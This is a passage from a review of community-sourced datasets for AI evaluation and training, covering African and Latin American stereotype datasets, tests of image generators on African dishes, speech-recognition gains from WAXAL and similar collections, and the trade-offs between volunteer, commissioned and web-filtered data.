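A written survey in English would have excluded even more people in much of Africa, so Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026) collected stereotypes for *SAFARI* by telephone in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Two organisations working in the region, Mantaray Africa and RAIN Africa, recruited 410 people, with at least 100 in each country and quotas based on the main ethnic groups. Participants were aged from 18 to over 65.

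Mantaray's interviewers spoke to people in their preferred language for up to 15 minutes. They asked for 10 to 15 stereotypes, with no more than three about any one identity and no more than five about any one kind of identity, such as profession. These limits kept participants from spending the whole call on one group. Participants also rated how offensive and how common each stereotype was, and earned more than the local minimum wage.

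SAFARI contains 3,534 stereotypes in English and 3,206 entries in 15 local languages. More than half concern ethnic groups within the four countries. Verma and colleagues describe the overlap with earlier resources as minimal. The Swahili part of SAFARI shares only four identity terms with the Swahili part of a multilingual successor to *SeeGULL*, and adds 168. StereoSet, an older crowdsourced dataset, includes seven African nationalities, but all its contributors were in the United States.

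That last contrast supports asking Africans about Africa, but it is little evidence on whether to ask through a platform or a local organisation. SPICE and a Latin American dataset, which Verma and colleagues also mention, were unlikely to overlap with SAFARI because they concern other continents. Even the Swahili comparison is imperfect, because the *SeeGULL* projects deal with geographical identities while SAFARI accepted any identity, so its new terms could include a teacher or a policeman.

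The total number of entries in a dataset is a poor measure of how well it covers marginalised people, because some entries are about other groups. SAFARI has 327 stereotypes about professions, many of them complaints that police take bribes or politicians lie. These are useful for testing a model, but the police aren't a marginalised community. Other entries clearly concern vulnerable groups, such as accusations of witchcraft against the Ewe in Ghana and the Kisii and Kamba in Kenya.

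### Quotas and small groups

In *AfriStereo*, Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025) used a much looser recruitment method for a similar dataset. Working from Dakar, they posted an online survey in English and French on social media and shared it through personal networks. The 107 respondents, who were not paid, supplied 1,163 stereotypes about the same kinds of subject.

| | SAFARI | AfriStereo |
|---|---|---|
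| Recruitment | Local organisations, with ethnic quotas | Social media and personal networks |
| Method | Telephone interview in a preferred language | Online survey in English or French |
| Payment | Above the local minimum wage | None |
| Participants | 410 | 107 |
| Largest national share | 26% (Kenya) | 68% (Nigeria) |
| Stereotypes per person | 8.6 | 10.9 |

The volunteers produced more per person, but only about a dozen were from Senegal, and most participants came from cities with good internet access. The difference in balance comes largely from SAFARI's quotas and the money to fill them, rather than from asking local people open questions, which both projects did.

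Quotas based on large groups still do little for small ones. SAFARI's Nigerian sample had 22 Hausa, 20 Yoruba and 20 Igbo participants, but six other groups had only one participant each. Verma and colleagues count 56 ethnic groups across the four countries, but this count relies on how people described themselves. For example, the South African list has separate entries for "Tsonga", a people, and "Xitsonga", their language, and one person answered "African". Collecting data by telephone also excluded people in remote areas without a phone or a reliable signal, as Verma and colleagues acknowledge.

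### What was lost through English

People answered in 15 or more languages, but the interviewers wrote down nearly all the answers in English. Many interviewers spoke a local language fluently but were not used to writing it, and standard keyboards lack some of the necessary characters. Professional linguists later translated the English notes back into the original languages. The exception was Swahili, which interviewers could write down directly.

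The Igbo text in SAFARI is therefore a linguist's translation of an interviewer's English summary, not the words of an Igbo speaker. A pun, a proverb or a precise insult could be lost in translation, and the interviewers noticed that stereotypes often became less offensive in English. Participants' ratings preserve some of this information, since a developer can see that a mild-looking phrase scored 5 out of 5. But the ratings don't show the original wording, and a content filter trained on the softened version might not recognise it.

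AfriStereo has a similar weakness because team members translated the French answers into English without systematically translating them back to check for errors. In both projects, people could speak or write more freely than in an English survey, but developers received a version shaped by English.

### Testing six models on SAFARI

Verma and colleagues ran the same kind of sentence test as SPICE on six models that were at or near the frontier in late 2025, using English and one local language for each country. The table shows how often the newest model from each of three companies endorsed a stereotype.

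| Country and language | GPT-5.1: English / local | Claude Opus 4.5: English / local | Gemini 3 Pro: English / local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya (Swahili) | 22.0% / 17.0% | 28.5% / 26.9% | 36.2% / 38.8% |
| Ghana (Akan) | 9.3% / 19.5% | 14.1% / 29.5% | 21.4% / 34.4% |
| Nigeria (Hausa) | 7.8% / 16.8% | 15.8% / 30.2% | 18.7% / 30.7% |
| South Africa (Zulu) | 4.5% / 4.2% | 12.1% / 17.8% | 16.0% / 18.6% |

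In Verma and colleagues' figures for six models and four countries, the stereotyping rate was higher in the local language than in English in 17 of 24 cases. Five of the seven exceptions were in Swahili. For Akan and Hausa, every model did worse in the local language, often by a wide margin, so a developer who tested only in English would have underestimated the problem. Verma and colleagues nevertheless emphasise that models often stereotype more in English, and suggest that weak support for local languages may explain it.

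Newer models weren't safer on this test. Gemini 3 Pro had a higher rate than Gemini 2.5 in every country and both languages. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o in seven of eight comparisons. The reason isn't clear. A model that is better at Hausa may also have learned more of what people write in it, or it may be more likely to guess when the sentences don't give the answer.

The results show that SAFARI's stereotypes are relevant to widely used models. But Verma and colleagues didn't run the six models on a crowdsourced list from the same countries, so the results don't show whether SAFARI's method found stereotypes that a paid crowd would have missed.

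### HESEIA against crowdsourced lists

*HESEIA* (Ivetta, Gomez and colleagues, 2025), a Latin American project, compared its dataset with crowdsourced data. The dataset was built through a free course on AI bias for 370 secondary school teachers, mostly from around Córdoba in Argentina. About 35% of the teachers lived in rural areas. They then ran lessons for 5,370 students. Nobody received a wage, but the teachers got an accredited course that cost about $300 per teacher to provide.

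Teachers and students wrote 45,416 Spanish sentences about stereotypes in their school subjects and communities. A music class, for example, contributed the stereotype that cuarteto, a popular style from Córdoba, is for uneducated people. A crowdworker in the United States would be unlikely to supply that example. For almost every kind of identity in the dataset, more than half the sentences about it combined it with another, such as gender with age.

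The researchers asked four models, all now old, whether each sentence in HESEIA expressed a stereotype. They repeated the test with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two datasets written by American crowd workers, and with a Spanish version of CrowS-Pairs. GPT-4o mini failed to recognise the stereotype in 37% of the HESEIA sentences, compared with 22% for the Spanish CrowS-Pairs and 25% for StereoSet. The other models also did worst on HESEIA, though for Mistral 7B the gap with StereoSet was under two percentage points. When models recognised a stereotype, they were also less likely to reject it if it came from HESEIA.

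This is closer to a direct test than anything in SPICE or SAFARI, because it used the same models and questions for both kinds of data. But the data also differed in region, language, subject matter and date. The models may have struggled because the sentences were Argentine rather than because of how they were collected, and paid workers in Córdoba could have written Argentine sentences too.

A deeper problem with the scoring is that HESEIA doesn't mark which sentences are stereotypes. It contains sets of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a teacher from Buenos Aires is rich or poor. A model that detects no stereotype in one version may be right, so some of the apparent difficulty could come from sentences that express no stereotype.

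### How much of each dataset is new?

*Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same lead author, measured the overlap between datasets. The team collected 4,789 associations from 83 people at a research workshop and an online hackathon. The software showed participants a nationality and an attribute, asked whether people in their region knew the association, and let them add others. It immediately added new entries to the pool for other people to check. This method combines closed and open questions, and discourages people from repeating associations already in the dataset.

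The researchers compared LACES with five other datasets: HESEIA, *SeeGULL*, CrowS-Pairs, BBQ and SHADES. Researchers wrote BBQ by hand, and 43 native or fluent speakers of 16 languages wrote the 304 stereotypes in SHADES (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025). Software compared the attributes by meaning and counted one as unique if no attribute in the other five datasets was similar enough.

| Dataset | Source of the entries | Share unique | Hours of people's time | Unique entries per hour |
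|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACES | Workshop and hackathon participants | 29.7% | 300 | 5.5 |
| HESEIA | Teachers and students | 27.8% | 8,535 | 1.5 |
| *SeeGULL* | A language model, with human checks | 19.6% | 1,155 | 5.8 |
| BBQ | Researchers | 15.4% | Not given | – |
| CrowS-Pairs | Paid crowd workers | 14.3% | Not given | – |
| SHADES | Native and fluent speakers | 10.9% | Not given | – |

HESEIA and LACES, the two Latin American community datasets, have the highest shares of unique content, about twice that of CrowS-Pairs. LACES started from a small set of HESEIA entries, which should have lowered both scores. SHADES also relied on people's knowledge of their own cultures, but it had the lowest share. Its contributors translated every stereotype into all 16 languages and recorded where people recognised it, which may favour widely shared beliefs. Gender stereotypes were by far the most common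 of those recognised in more than one region.

The community projects lose their lead when unique entries are counted per hour of people's time. *SeeGULL* produced slightly more per hour than LACES and almost four times as many as HESEIA. This comparison is rough, because HESEIA's hours also went towards teaching thousands of students about bias, and *SeeGULL*'s exclude the work of building and running the language model. It still suggests that accounting for people's time can reverse the ranking. The counts are also hard to interpret. LACES has 842 attributes but is counted as having 1,650 unique ones, presumably because the software counted some several times.

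Uniqueness also depends heavily on the topic. The largest category in LACES is food, with 792 entries, such as the association of Chile with the drink piscola. Landmarks and geography account for another 609. CrowS-Pairs contains little of this because its makers wanted sentences about discrimination. Only 338 LACES entries describe negative traits, and people from other countries supplied about three quarters of those. The dataset groups people only by nationality, so it can show what Latin Americans think of Bolivians but not what Bolivians think of Bolivia's Indigenous peoples.

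LACES also offers some evidence on whether people are frank about their own group. Participants rated how well known each stereotype was, from 1 to 5. Positive stereotypes about their own nationality averaged 4.27, negative ones about their own nationality 3.51, and negative ones about other nationalities 3.43. Participants may have rated the positive ones higher to protect their country's image, especially at a workshop with colleagues in the room. But they were at least as ready to confirm negative stereotypes about their own country as about others, so the difference was mainly a greater readiness to confirm positive ones.

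### Local knowledge without local control

Google funded SPICE and SAFARI, and its researchers led both. Google chose to collect stereotypes, designed the questions, fixed the format and published the results. Its local partners influenced recruitment, wording and translation, and participants decided what to write or say, but neither group could have changed the subject of the dataset. Judged by who set the task, both projects are closer to top-down crowdsourcing than the phrase "community-engaged" in their titles suggests.

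SPICE and SAFARI test the value of open questions and local recruitment, and the evidence for both is fairly good. With money and some patience, a company could adopt both without giving communities any authority over the data. This is encouraging for anyone who mainly wants better coverage, but it also means that the extra stereotypes in SPICE and SAFARI are not evidence that community control improves coverage.

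HESEIA gave its participants more say. Teachers helped to write the consent form, planned their own lessons and could keep their students' work out of the dataset by using paper. Because the work took place in schools, students had to avoid overtly offensive material, which probably excluded some of the worst stereotypes. Disability received the least attention of any subject. A requester with no duty to protect children could have collected more of the worst stereotypes and more data about disability.

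SHADES went furthest in sharing decisions. Its contributors discussed and agreed on what counted as a stereotype, and all of them became authors. Mitchell and colleagues still distinguish this from development by a local community, and warn that the dataset may lack stereotypes known to minorities within a region. Some languages had only two contributors, so stereotypes about a small minority may be missing if neither contributor thought of them.

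## Do AI systems then work better for these communities?

Even a detailed dataset about a community may not change the AI systems its members use. That depends largely on whether developers use the data to test systems or to train them.

### From dataset to system

Testing a model takes relatively little data. World Wide Dishes has only 765 dishes, but if they were a random sample and a model got 40% of them wrong, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but to fix it, the developer still has to see the result, care about it and change the system.

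Training on the data can fix the problem, but a small dataset can easily have little effect when mixed with much more data. If each dish entry were 200 tokens long, the whole dataset would have about 153,000 tokens, or roughly one in 18 million if mixed into the 2.7 trillion English tokens of mC4. Filters may also remove part of a community's data before training starts, as Hong and colleagues found with captions that mention transgender people.

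The usual training method then gives small groups little weight, because it adjusts the model to reduce its average error over all the examples:

average error = Σ (group's share of the examples) × (error on that group)

If a community supplies 1% of the examples, cutting the model's error on those examples by 20 percentage points lowers the average error by only 0.2 points. Cutting the error on everyone else's examples by about 0.2 points has the same effect. A change that helps the majority slightly and harms the community badly can therefore lower the average error. Hall and colleagues likewise attribute models' poor results for marginalised groups partly to those groups' negligible share of the training examples.

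Developers can avoid much of this dilution through fine-tuning, a second round of training on a smaller, chosen dataset. But a change that helps one group in that dataset can still harm another. In *WaxalNet*, Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one speech recogniser on 19 African languages together. They measured its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. When they trained it four times as long, the rate fell from 40.5% to 36.7% for Tigrinya, which had plenty of recordings, but rose from 33.1% to 35.0% for Acholi, which had far fewer.

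Data from these communities can improve AI systems only if developers use it, and some do. Google's training data for the models in *Large vocabulary speech recognition for languages of Africa* (2022) included 1,406 hours of Kinyarwanda speech, mostly from Common Voice volunteers. Four years after ORBIT's release, *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) used its videos by blind and low-vision people to test models.

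### Testing models with World Wide Dishes

In *The World Wide Recipe*, Magomere, Ishida and colleagues (2024) used the dishes to test three image generators that are now old: OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, and Stable Diffusion 2.1. They chose 30 dishes from each of five African countries and made a similar list for the United States. For each dish, they generated five images from a simple prompt containing the dish's name. Volunteers from each country then answered questions about the images, including whether they showed the right food.

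| Country | DALL-E 2: correct dish | DALL-E 3: correct dish | Stable Diffusion 2.1: correct dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 76.9% | 83.2% | 41.6% |
| South Africa | 31.9% | 54.1% | 16.4% |
| Kenya | 22.8% | 39.3% | 16.2% |
| Algeria | 5.1% | 28.8% | 9.5% |
| Nigeria | 18.0% | 15.6% | 4.4% |
| Cameroon | 19.0% | 14.6% | 3.0% |

DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2 in four countries but slightly worse in Nigeria and Cameroon. Reviewers rated almost all of its Cameroonian images as clear and recognisable, so most were clear pictures of the wrong food. When the generators didn't know an African dish, they tended to draw a generic soup or stew, often in a rough clay bowl. Nigerian reviewers found 31.5% of images disturbing, compared with 3.1% for American reviewers.

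Each country had its own reviewers, who may have differed in strictness, and some dishes had only one reviewer. This could explain a small gap between two countries, but is unlikely to explain the gap between 83% and 15%.

Magomere and colleagues also tried to automate the review, since volunteers can't check millions of images. They used CLIP to measure how closely each image matched descriptions such as "fancy" or "greasy". CLIP associated African food with the negative descriptions, consistent with the reviewers' comments, but it did the same for North American food, which the American reviewers had mostly found acceptable. A developer who relied on the software alone would have missed much of the difference that reviewers saw between the two.

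Some failures weren't caused by missing training data. DALL-E wouldn't generate an image of *maharagwe ya nazi*, a Kenyan and Tanzanian dish of kidney beans in coconut milk, apparently because *nazi*, the Swahili word for coconut, looks like an offensive English word. More photographs of the dish wouldn't help if a safety filter blocks its name.

The same paper tested what language models knew about the dishes. GPT-3.5 named a correct country for 61% of African dishes, 96% of Asian ones and 91% of European ones. Of the utensils that either GPT-3.5 or the contributor listed for a dish, both listed an average of 34% for African dishes and 61% for European ones. On ingredients, GPT-3.5 did slightly better for African dishes than for European ones, at 34% against 32%. GPT-3.5 also judged whether countries and ingredients matched, so its own mistakes may have affected the scores.

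Models sometimes responded that a dish did not exist. The smaller version of Llama 3 described *aliwa tizalfawen*, an Algerian dish, as made up and then described an imaginary lamb stew. Magomere and colleagues say this happened most with African dishes, but it was rare everywhere. For the larger Llama 3, the rate was higher for European dishes (3.4%) than for African ones (1.2%), though 3.4% of the 58 European dishes is only two dishes.

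Later image generators still make this kind of mistake. According to *CuRe* (2025), Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Ideogram 2.0 couldn't draw banku, a Ghanaian dumpling, from its name and region. When the prompt also gave its category, the picture looked more plausible, but a Ghanaian reviewer saw a generic dumpling. Automatic scoring tools rated it too highly. One dish doesn't show how much the generators have improved overall.

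Models also struggle to interpret images, even for well-documented cuisines. In *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), GPT-5 had to match each Chinese dish to one of four regional cuisines. It was right 58% of the time from a photograph alone, 68% from the photograph and the dish's name, and about 70% from the name alone, so adding the photograph to the name didn't help. Newer models can't be assumed to be fairer either, since several stereotyped more than their predecessors in SAFARI's tests.

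### Measured gains from training

The best evidence on training comes from four datasets. For GeoDE, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 workers, through Appen, to photograph 40 kinds of object in six world regions. For ORBIT (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021), 77 blind and low-vision people filmed objects with their phones and named them. For ASL Citizen (Desai, Berger and colleagues, 2023), 52 people who are Deaf or hard of hearing contributed videos of 2,731 American Sign Language signs. For WAXAL, a Google project (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026), African universities and other local organisations recorded 5,021 people describing pictures in 19 languages.

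| Dataset | Measure | Without it | With it | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDE | Objects recognised | 66.9% | 87.8% | Other GeoDE photos |
| GeoDE | Objects recognised | 60% | 69% | Dollar Street, photos of homes in 63 countries |
| ORBIT | Video frames recognised | 43–61% | 65–71% | Videos by 17 other ORBIT users |
| ASL Citizen | Signs recognised | 8.5% | 74.2% | 1,075 signs by people absent from the training data |
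| WAXAL, with the Whisper recogniser | Word error rate (lower is better) | 122.5% | 51.2% | Other WAXAL speakers |

A word error rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can add words that nobody said. The baselines also differ. GeoDE and ASL Citizen are compared with data from the web, ORBIT with a large collection of existing image datasets, and WAXAL with a recogniser that had no extra training. None of these comparisons is between a community-led dataset and a top-down one of the same size, so they can show that the new data helped but not which form of crowdsourcing works better.

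### More data or better data?

The clearest evidence comes from GeoDE, because Ramaswamy and colleagues trained two models on the same number of images, 38,353. One used only ImageNet photos, and for the other they replaced 29,820 of those with GeoDE photos. The improvement therefore can't be due to more training images.

Some of the improvement comes from the new photos' similarity to the test photos. Workers took both sets following the same instructions, and accuracy rose by 20 points even for Europe, which ImageNet already covered well. Accuracy for Africa rose by 24 points. The extra four points are probably closer to the benefit of covering the region, and they roughly halved Africa's gap with Europe, from 7.2 points to 3.3. The rise on Dollar Street is better evidence of a general improvement because other photographers took those pictures. Accuracy there still fell for some objects,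 including dustbins, which dropped from 76% to 68%.

GeoDE was crowdsourced entirely from the top down. The researchers chose the objects, wrote the rules and own the copyright, and each image cost $1.08. A requester who recruits across regions and pays for photos can evidently improve a system for people whom earlier datasets neglected. But GeoDE contains only the 40 kinds of object the researchers chose.

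The gains from training on ORBIT also can't be explained by the amount of data. ORBIT's users teach a phone to recognise their own belongings, such as keys or a white cane, by filming each one a few times. Massiceti and colleagues trained four systems to learn from such short videos. On videos of single objects, the systems did 6 to 28 percentage points better after training on ORBIT's 2.7 million video frames than after training on Meta-Dataset, which has about 53 million images.

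The images in Meta-Dataset mostly show centred, well-lit objects. Blind people's videos are more often blurred or badly framed, and a hand may hide part of the object. Training on such videos prepares a system for the way blind people will use it. Contributors therefore needed to be blind or have low vision, or at least to film in the same way, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they needed control over this top-down project to produce useful videos. Results varied widely between users. In cluttered rooms, one of the systems recognised the object in as few as a quarter of the frames for some people.

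ASL Citizen's result is harder to interpret. Desai and colleagues compared the dataset with WLASL, which was scraped from the web. They first trained a model on each dataset and tested it on videos from the same dataset. The ASL Citizen model scored 63.1% and the WLASL model 32.5%, but ASL Citizen had more than 2.5 times as many training videos. To measure the effect of size, they retrained the ASL Citizen model on parts of its data.

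| Training videos | Signs recognised, out of all 2,731 |
|---|---|
| 10,924 | 16.2% |
| 20,077 | 48.1% |
| 30,116 | 59.2% |
| 40,154 | 63.1% |

WLASL had at most about 16,000 training videos. Interpolating linearly between the first two rows gives roughly 34% at that size, barely above WLASL's 32.5%. Dataset size could therefore explain nearly all of the headline difference, although ASL Citizen's test was harder because it had more signs and only unfamiliar signers.

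The quality of the data mattered much more when both models were tested on the same videos. The WLASL model recognised 8.5% of the 1,075 signs that the datasets share. Even the smallest version of the ASL Citizen model recognised 16.2%, although it had more than twice as many signs to choose from. The test videos came from ASL Citizen, which gave its model an advantage, but they also resemble what a person would record on a webcam to look up a sign.

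The collection method probably helped. Deaf researchers worked on every part of the project and recruited fluent signers through mailing lists and their own networks. Contributors watched a sign and recorded their own version, so the team knew which sign each video showed. People who scrape videos have to guess the signs from English captions, and even linguists struggle to label signs consistently. However, the team set the vocabulary and paid contributors a $30 gift card for every 300 videos. A company could copy much of this procedure if it hired Deaf researchers and signers.

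### African speech recognition

WAXAL's gains are large, but they are weaker evidence about the method of collection because they come from comparing a recogniser with no extra training to the same recogniser trained on many hours of speech in the right language. Almost any competent collection should help. *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (2025) measured how the amount of training speech affected recognition of Kinyarwanda. The word error rate fell from 44.4% without extra training to 12.5% after 50 hours of speech, 9.8% after 200 and 7.1% with the full dataset. Most of the improvement came from the first 50 hours, so a modest collection in a neglected language may help more than a much larger addition to a well-served one.

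The improvement extends beyond WAXAL's own recordings. On Common Voice recordings in four languages, training on WAXAL cut Whisper's error rate from 128% to 68%, a big improvement, though the system still gets most words wrong. Olufemi and colleagues got better results with a newer recogniser, Omnilingual. Their fine-tuned version averaged 31.5% errors across the 19 languages, compared with 52.3% for the best system without WAXAL training.

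Results varied widely around these averages. In Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language, the error rate fell from 85.2% to 36.6%. In Lingala, an existing recogniser with no WAXAL training already had an error rate of 29.5%, slightly lower than that of any model the team trained. Fine-tuning Omnilingual on spontaneous speech also raised its error rate when transcribing people reading aloud, from 36.7% to 42.0% across six languages.

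Some failures came from the speech recogniser's design. Whisper splits text into pieces smaller than a single letter of Amharic's script, and after fine-tuning, more than half of its Amharic transcripts contained corrupted characters. In Malagasy, it mostly repeated the same syllable. Its error rates were 93% for Amharic and 106% for Malagasy. Google's Gemma 3n, trained on the same recordings, had error rates of 41% and 23%, so collecting more Malagasy speech would have been a poor way to fix Whisper.

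The devices people own may also be unable to run more accurate systems. Olufemi and colleagues' most accurate recogniser needed 10.5 GB of memory and, on a single processor thread, took four to five times the length of a recording to transcribe it. A smaller version needed 3.2 GB and easily kept up with the speech, but its error rate averaged 35.0%.

An improvement for a language may not reach all its speakers. *Voices Unheard* (2024) found an average gap of 12 percentage points between standard Yorùbá and its regional dialects in two older speech recognisers. Combining datasets doesn't guarantee a dependable product either. *Nufo* (2026) combines 175 hours of Ewe from WAXAL, Common Voice and a collection of Bible recordings, but its recognisers still have word error rates of about 30% to 46%. A speaker could use such a system to search for a topic, but would have to correct every dictated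 message.

### When recognition helps the wrong people

More accurate facial recognition doesn't always benefit the people it recognises. Hall and colleagues describe how the technology often failed on Black faces, partly because the training datasets contained too few of them. Some companies use it to verify workers' identities, and some landlords use it to watch tenants in low-income housing. Adding more photographs of Black people to the datasets could stop a worker from being locked out of an account, but it could also help a landlord track who visits whom. Tenants who object to being watched have little reason to help improve the technology.

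Speech recognition creates a similar problem. Without it, a government that records phone calls in a minority language needs people who speak the language to listen to them. With a recogniser, it can search thousands of hours automatically and find many of the calls that mention a protest, even if the recogniser misses a third of the words. Diack and colleagues removed personal information from WAXAL, but acknowledge that a person's accent and language may still reveal their background. WAXAL's local partners own the data they collected, but the dataset's public licence lets anyone train on it, including a police force.

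One reply is that being absent from the data offers poor protection, because organisations often use inaccurate systems anyway and the people they misidentify suffer for it. An innocent tenant is better off with a camera that doesn't mistake them for somebody else. This argument is persuasive when the system is already in use and can't be removed, but much less so when poor accuracy is the main thing stopping a landlord from buying it, because the new data would then lead to the surveillance.

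Projects can also choose data that is more useful to the community than to anyone who wants to surveil it. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked workers to keep people and number plates out of their photographs, and under 1% of the images contained identifying information. A model that recognises Nigerian stoves is also of little use for police surveillance. Desai and colleagues collected signs for a dictionary because it would be useful to signers, and noted that Deaf communities have rejected other technology as intrusive, clumsy or insensitive. The researchers still had to show contributors' faces, since facial expressions are part of signing, but they blurred other people and sensitive objects in the background.

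A community that wants evidence of unfair treatment could also build a small private test, keep its data out of training, and publish the error rates without releasing the recordings. The results might still encourage a developer to collect data about the group elsewhere, so this protects the contributors better than the group as a whole.

The helpful uses of speech recognition are difficult to separate from the harmful ones. Software that lets a farmer dictate a message can also transcribe the farmer's calls. Speakers who fear having their calls transcribed more than they want dictation have good reason to stay out of the dataset, even if voice assistants then continue to misunderstand them.

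## Can community-led collection work at large scale?

Training a model takes a lot of data, so some projects have tried to grow by using software to find or translate it, and others by paying local organisations to collect it. Both approaches can add many entries without giving the community more control over the data.

### SEA-VL's volunteers and its web filter

*Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia et al., 2025) compares three ways of collecting images of Southeast Asian culture for the SEA-VL dataset: asking volunteers for photographs, filtering pictures from the web, and generating pictures with AI. Volunteers had to submit their own photographs, hide any faces or number plates, and write captions in English and their native language. At least two people were then supposed to check each image.

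| Method | Time | Images | Judged relevant | Caption quality, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 85 days | About 10,000 submitted, 8,018 accepted | At least 89% | 2.94 |
| Web filtering | 4 days | 1.28 million | About 85% | 2.42 |

The paper gives conflicting totals for the web images. The table uses 1.28 million, the number left after the researchers removed duplicates, but another passage gives about 495,000. At their pace, the volunteers would need almost 30 years to make 1.28 million submissions.

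The filter may be less accurate than the 85% in the table, which comes from samples of three image collections. The researchers then ran the filter on two much larger collections, COYO and LAION. In the COYO sample, only 78% to 82% of the pictures that passed were relevant, and the samples included nothing from LAION. The researchers estimate that 80% of the pictures in the finished dataset are relevant, which would leave about 256,000 irrelevant ones.

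Much of the time saved was in checking. An average of 2.6 reviewers checked each accepted photograph, making about 21,000 reviews in total. People made about 2,750 judgements to choose the filter's threshold, which software then applied to 1.28 billion pictures.

### Where the filter got its examples

The filter kept roughly 0.1% of the pictures it searched. It compared each one with a set of reference pictures that showed Southeast Asian culture, and kept it if

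(1 ÷ n) × Σ (similarity to each reference picture) ≥ 0.545

where *n* is the number of reference pictures. There were about 1,700 of these, from two existing datasets. Some 1,200 came from CVQA, whose makers had crowdsourced it and offered contributors co-authorship, as SEA-VL later did. The other 488 came from SEA-VQA, which covers landmarks and traditions. The four days therefore measure how long it took to extend earlier work, much of it by communities. A region with no such datasets would have to make the reference pictures first.

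Neither dataset covers Myanmar, Brunei or Timor-Leste. The filter could still find pictures from these countries that resembled their neighbours' culture, but it had no examples of anything specific to the three countries. Volunteers supplied 586 images relevant to Myanmar.

Averaging also favours typical pictures. Suppose 20 of the 1,700 reference pictures show boat races. A new picture of a boat race might score 0.9 against those 20 and 0.52 against the rest, for an average of about 0.525. The filter would discard it but keep a street scene that scored 0.55 against every reference picture.

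Unlike the web pictures, the volunteers' photographs also came with permission to use them and with captions in the volunteers' own languages. The researchers tried to generate captions for the web pictures with four AI models. The English captions were reasonable, but most models did poorly in the region's languages, and they often produced English when asked for Vietnamese.

Generated images did worst. On a scale from 1 (irrelevant) to 3 (correct), no generator averaged as high as 1.5 for food, landmarks or traditions, while real photographs scored close to 3. The researchers advise against using generated images for this purpose. They tested models available in early 2025, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, and current ones may do much better. But even those would have trouble drawing a local ceremony missing from their training data.

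Cahyawijaya and colleagues recommend web filtering for large training sets and volunteers for difficult tests. Filtering is sensible for subjects that people often photograph and post, but it is little help with speech in a language that hardly appears online.

### Aya's volunteers and its 513 million examples

Aya, led by the research arm of the company Cohere, collected examples of requests and good answers for training chatbots. According to *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024), 2,997 people from 119 countries registered. They spoke 134 languages, counting dialects, but the finished dataset covers 65, partly because some languages attracted too few contributions.

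Participation was very uneven. India had 346 registered users, while Afghanistan, Bulgaria, Kuwait and Tajikistan had one each. About 68% of users were men, and more than two thirds were aged 18 to 35. Unlike on the web, though, the imbalance didn't favour Europe. European languages made up 42 of the 101 the project first targeted, yet Europe, Latin America and other regions together accounted for only 13.8% of contributions. The 14 African languages accounted for 27.4%. Singh and colleagues suggest one explanation is that people differ in how badly they think current technology serves their language.

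Volunteers also changed the project. Wolof, a West African language, wasn't on the original list, but its speakers contributed so much that the organisers included it. The organisers at first required people to log in through Discord, a chat service, but added Google accounts as an option after learning that few people used Discord in some countries.

Aya's volunteers wrote or edited 204,114 examples, an average of 68 per registered user. The project also released a collection about 2,500 times larger, with 513 million examples in 114 languages, which it made mostly by machine-translating existing datasets or inserting their contents into templates. Fluent speakers wrote templates for this collection, but its size should not be taken as the amount volunteers wrote.

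The distinction matters for coverage as well as credit. Singh and colleagues share Tattle's concern that translated text can miss the local culture. The volunteers achieved a lot in producing the 204,114 examples, which are better evidence of what a community can do at scale than the 513 million.

### Meta's commissioned recordings

Other projects pay local people or organisations to collect the data. For *Omnilingual ASR*, a speech recogniser that covers more than 1,600 languages, Meta commissioned recordings in languages that were under-represented in existing datasets. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a target of ten hours from ten native speakers in each of 350 to 400 languages. The final training data contained 3,350 hours in 348 languages.

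Meta wrote more than 1,500 questions, such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many casual acquaintances. Contractors recruited paid speakers, who could skip questions or wander off the subject. One speaker who began by imagining life as a bird ended up describing how local birds nest. Open questions therefore let local knowledge into a top-down project, as they did in SPICE. But Meta chose the languages and required each to have an established writing system, which excluded languages that people only speak.

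Collecting so many languages at once also led to basic errors. Meta had speakers from a second contractor check small samples in 206 languages, and they found recordings or transcripts with the wrong language label in 20 of them. Different groups may use different names for one language, or one name for several. A local organisation working on its own language is less likely to mislabel it.

Meta also funded community projects and trained the recogniser on their data. Those projects and the commissioned recordings together supplied about 12,600 hours of transcribed speech. That is 7% to 10% of the total, depending on whether one uses the sum of Meta's figures for each source or the different total it states. Most of the rest came from licensed and internal collections.

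### African Next Voices

The largest of those community projects was African Next Voices. It released 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, according to Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025). The project's leaders, Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare (2025), say the Gates Foundation provided most of the money and Meta some of it.

African universities and research groups ran the collection, so the requesters were much closer to the speakers than Meta was. In South Africa, *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes teams of about three people for each of seven languages. Each team wrote at least 2,000 questions directly in its own language and could adapt the list of topics to suit local life.

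The researchers also took sentences from magazines, Wikipedia and government publications for people to read aloud. Some of these were in the wrong language. In one case the text was in English, but the speaker translated part of it into Zulu, so the transcript didn't match the recording. In Zulu and Sesotho, a speech recogniser trained on the data made fewer errors on spontaneous answers than on read sentences, but in Tshivenda it made more. The researchers blame the web text for many of the errors on read speech.

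The Kenyan team recruited through local mobilisers, often respected community figures. It paid nearly everyone involved, including speakers, translators, transcribers and the people who wrote the questions. But many people were uncomfortable giving the identity and phone numbers that the team needed to pay them, and many expected cash as soon as they had finished recording. The team's app also failed on older, cheaper phones, according to *AfriVoices-KE*.

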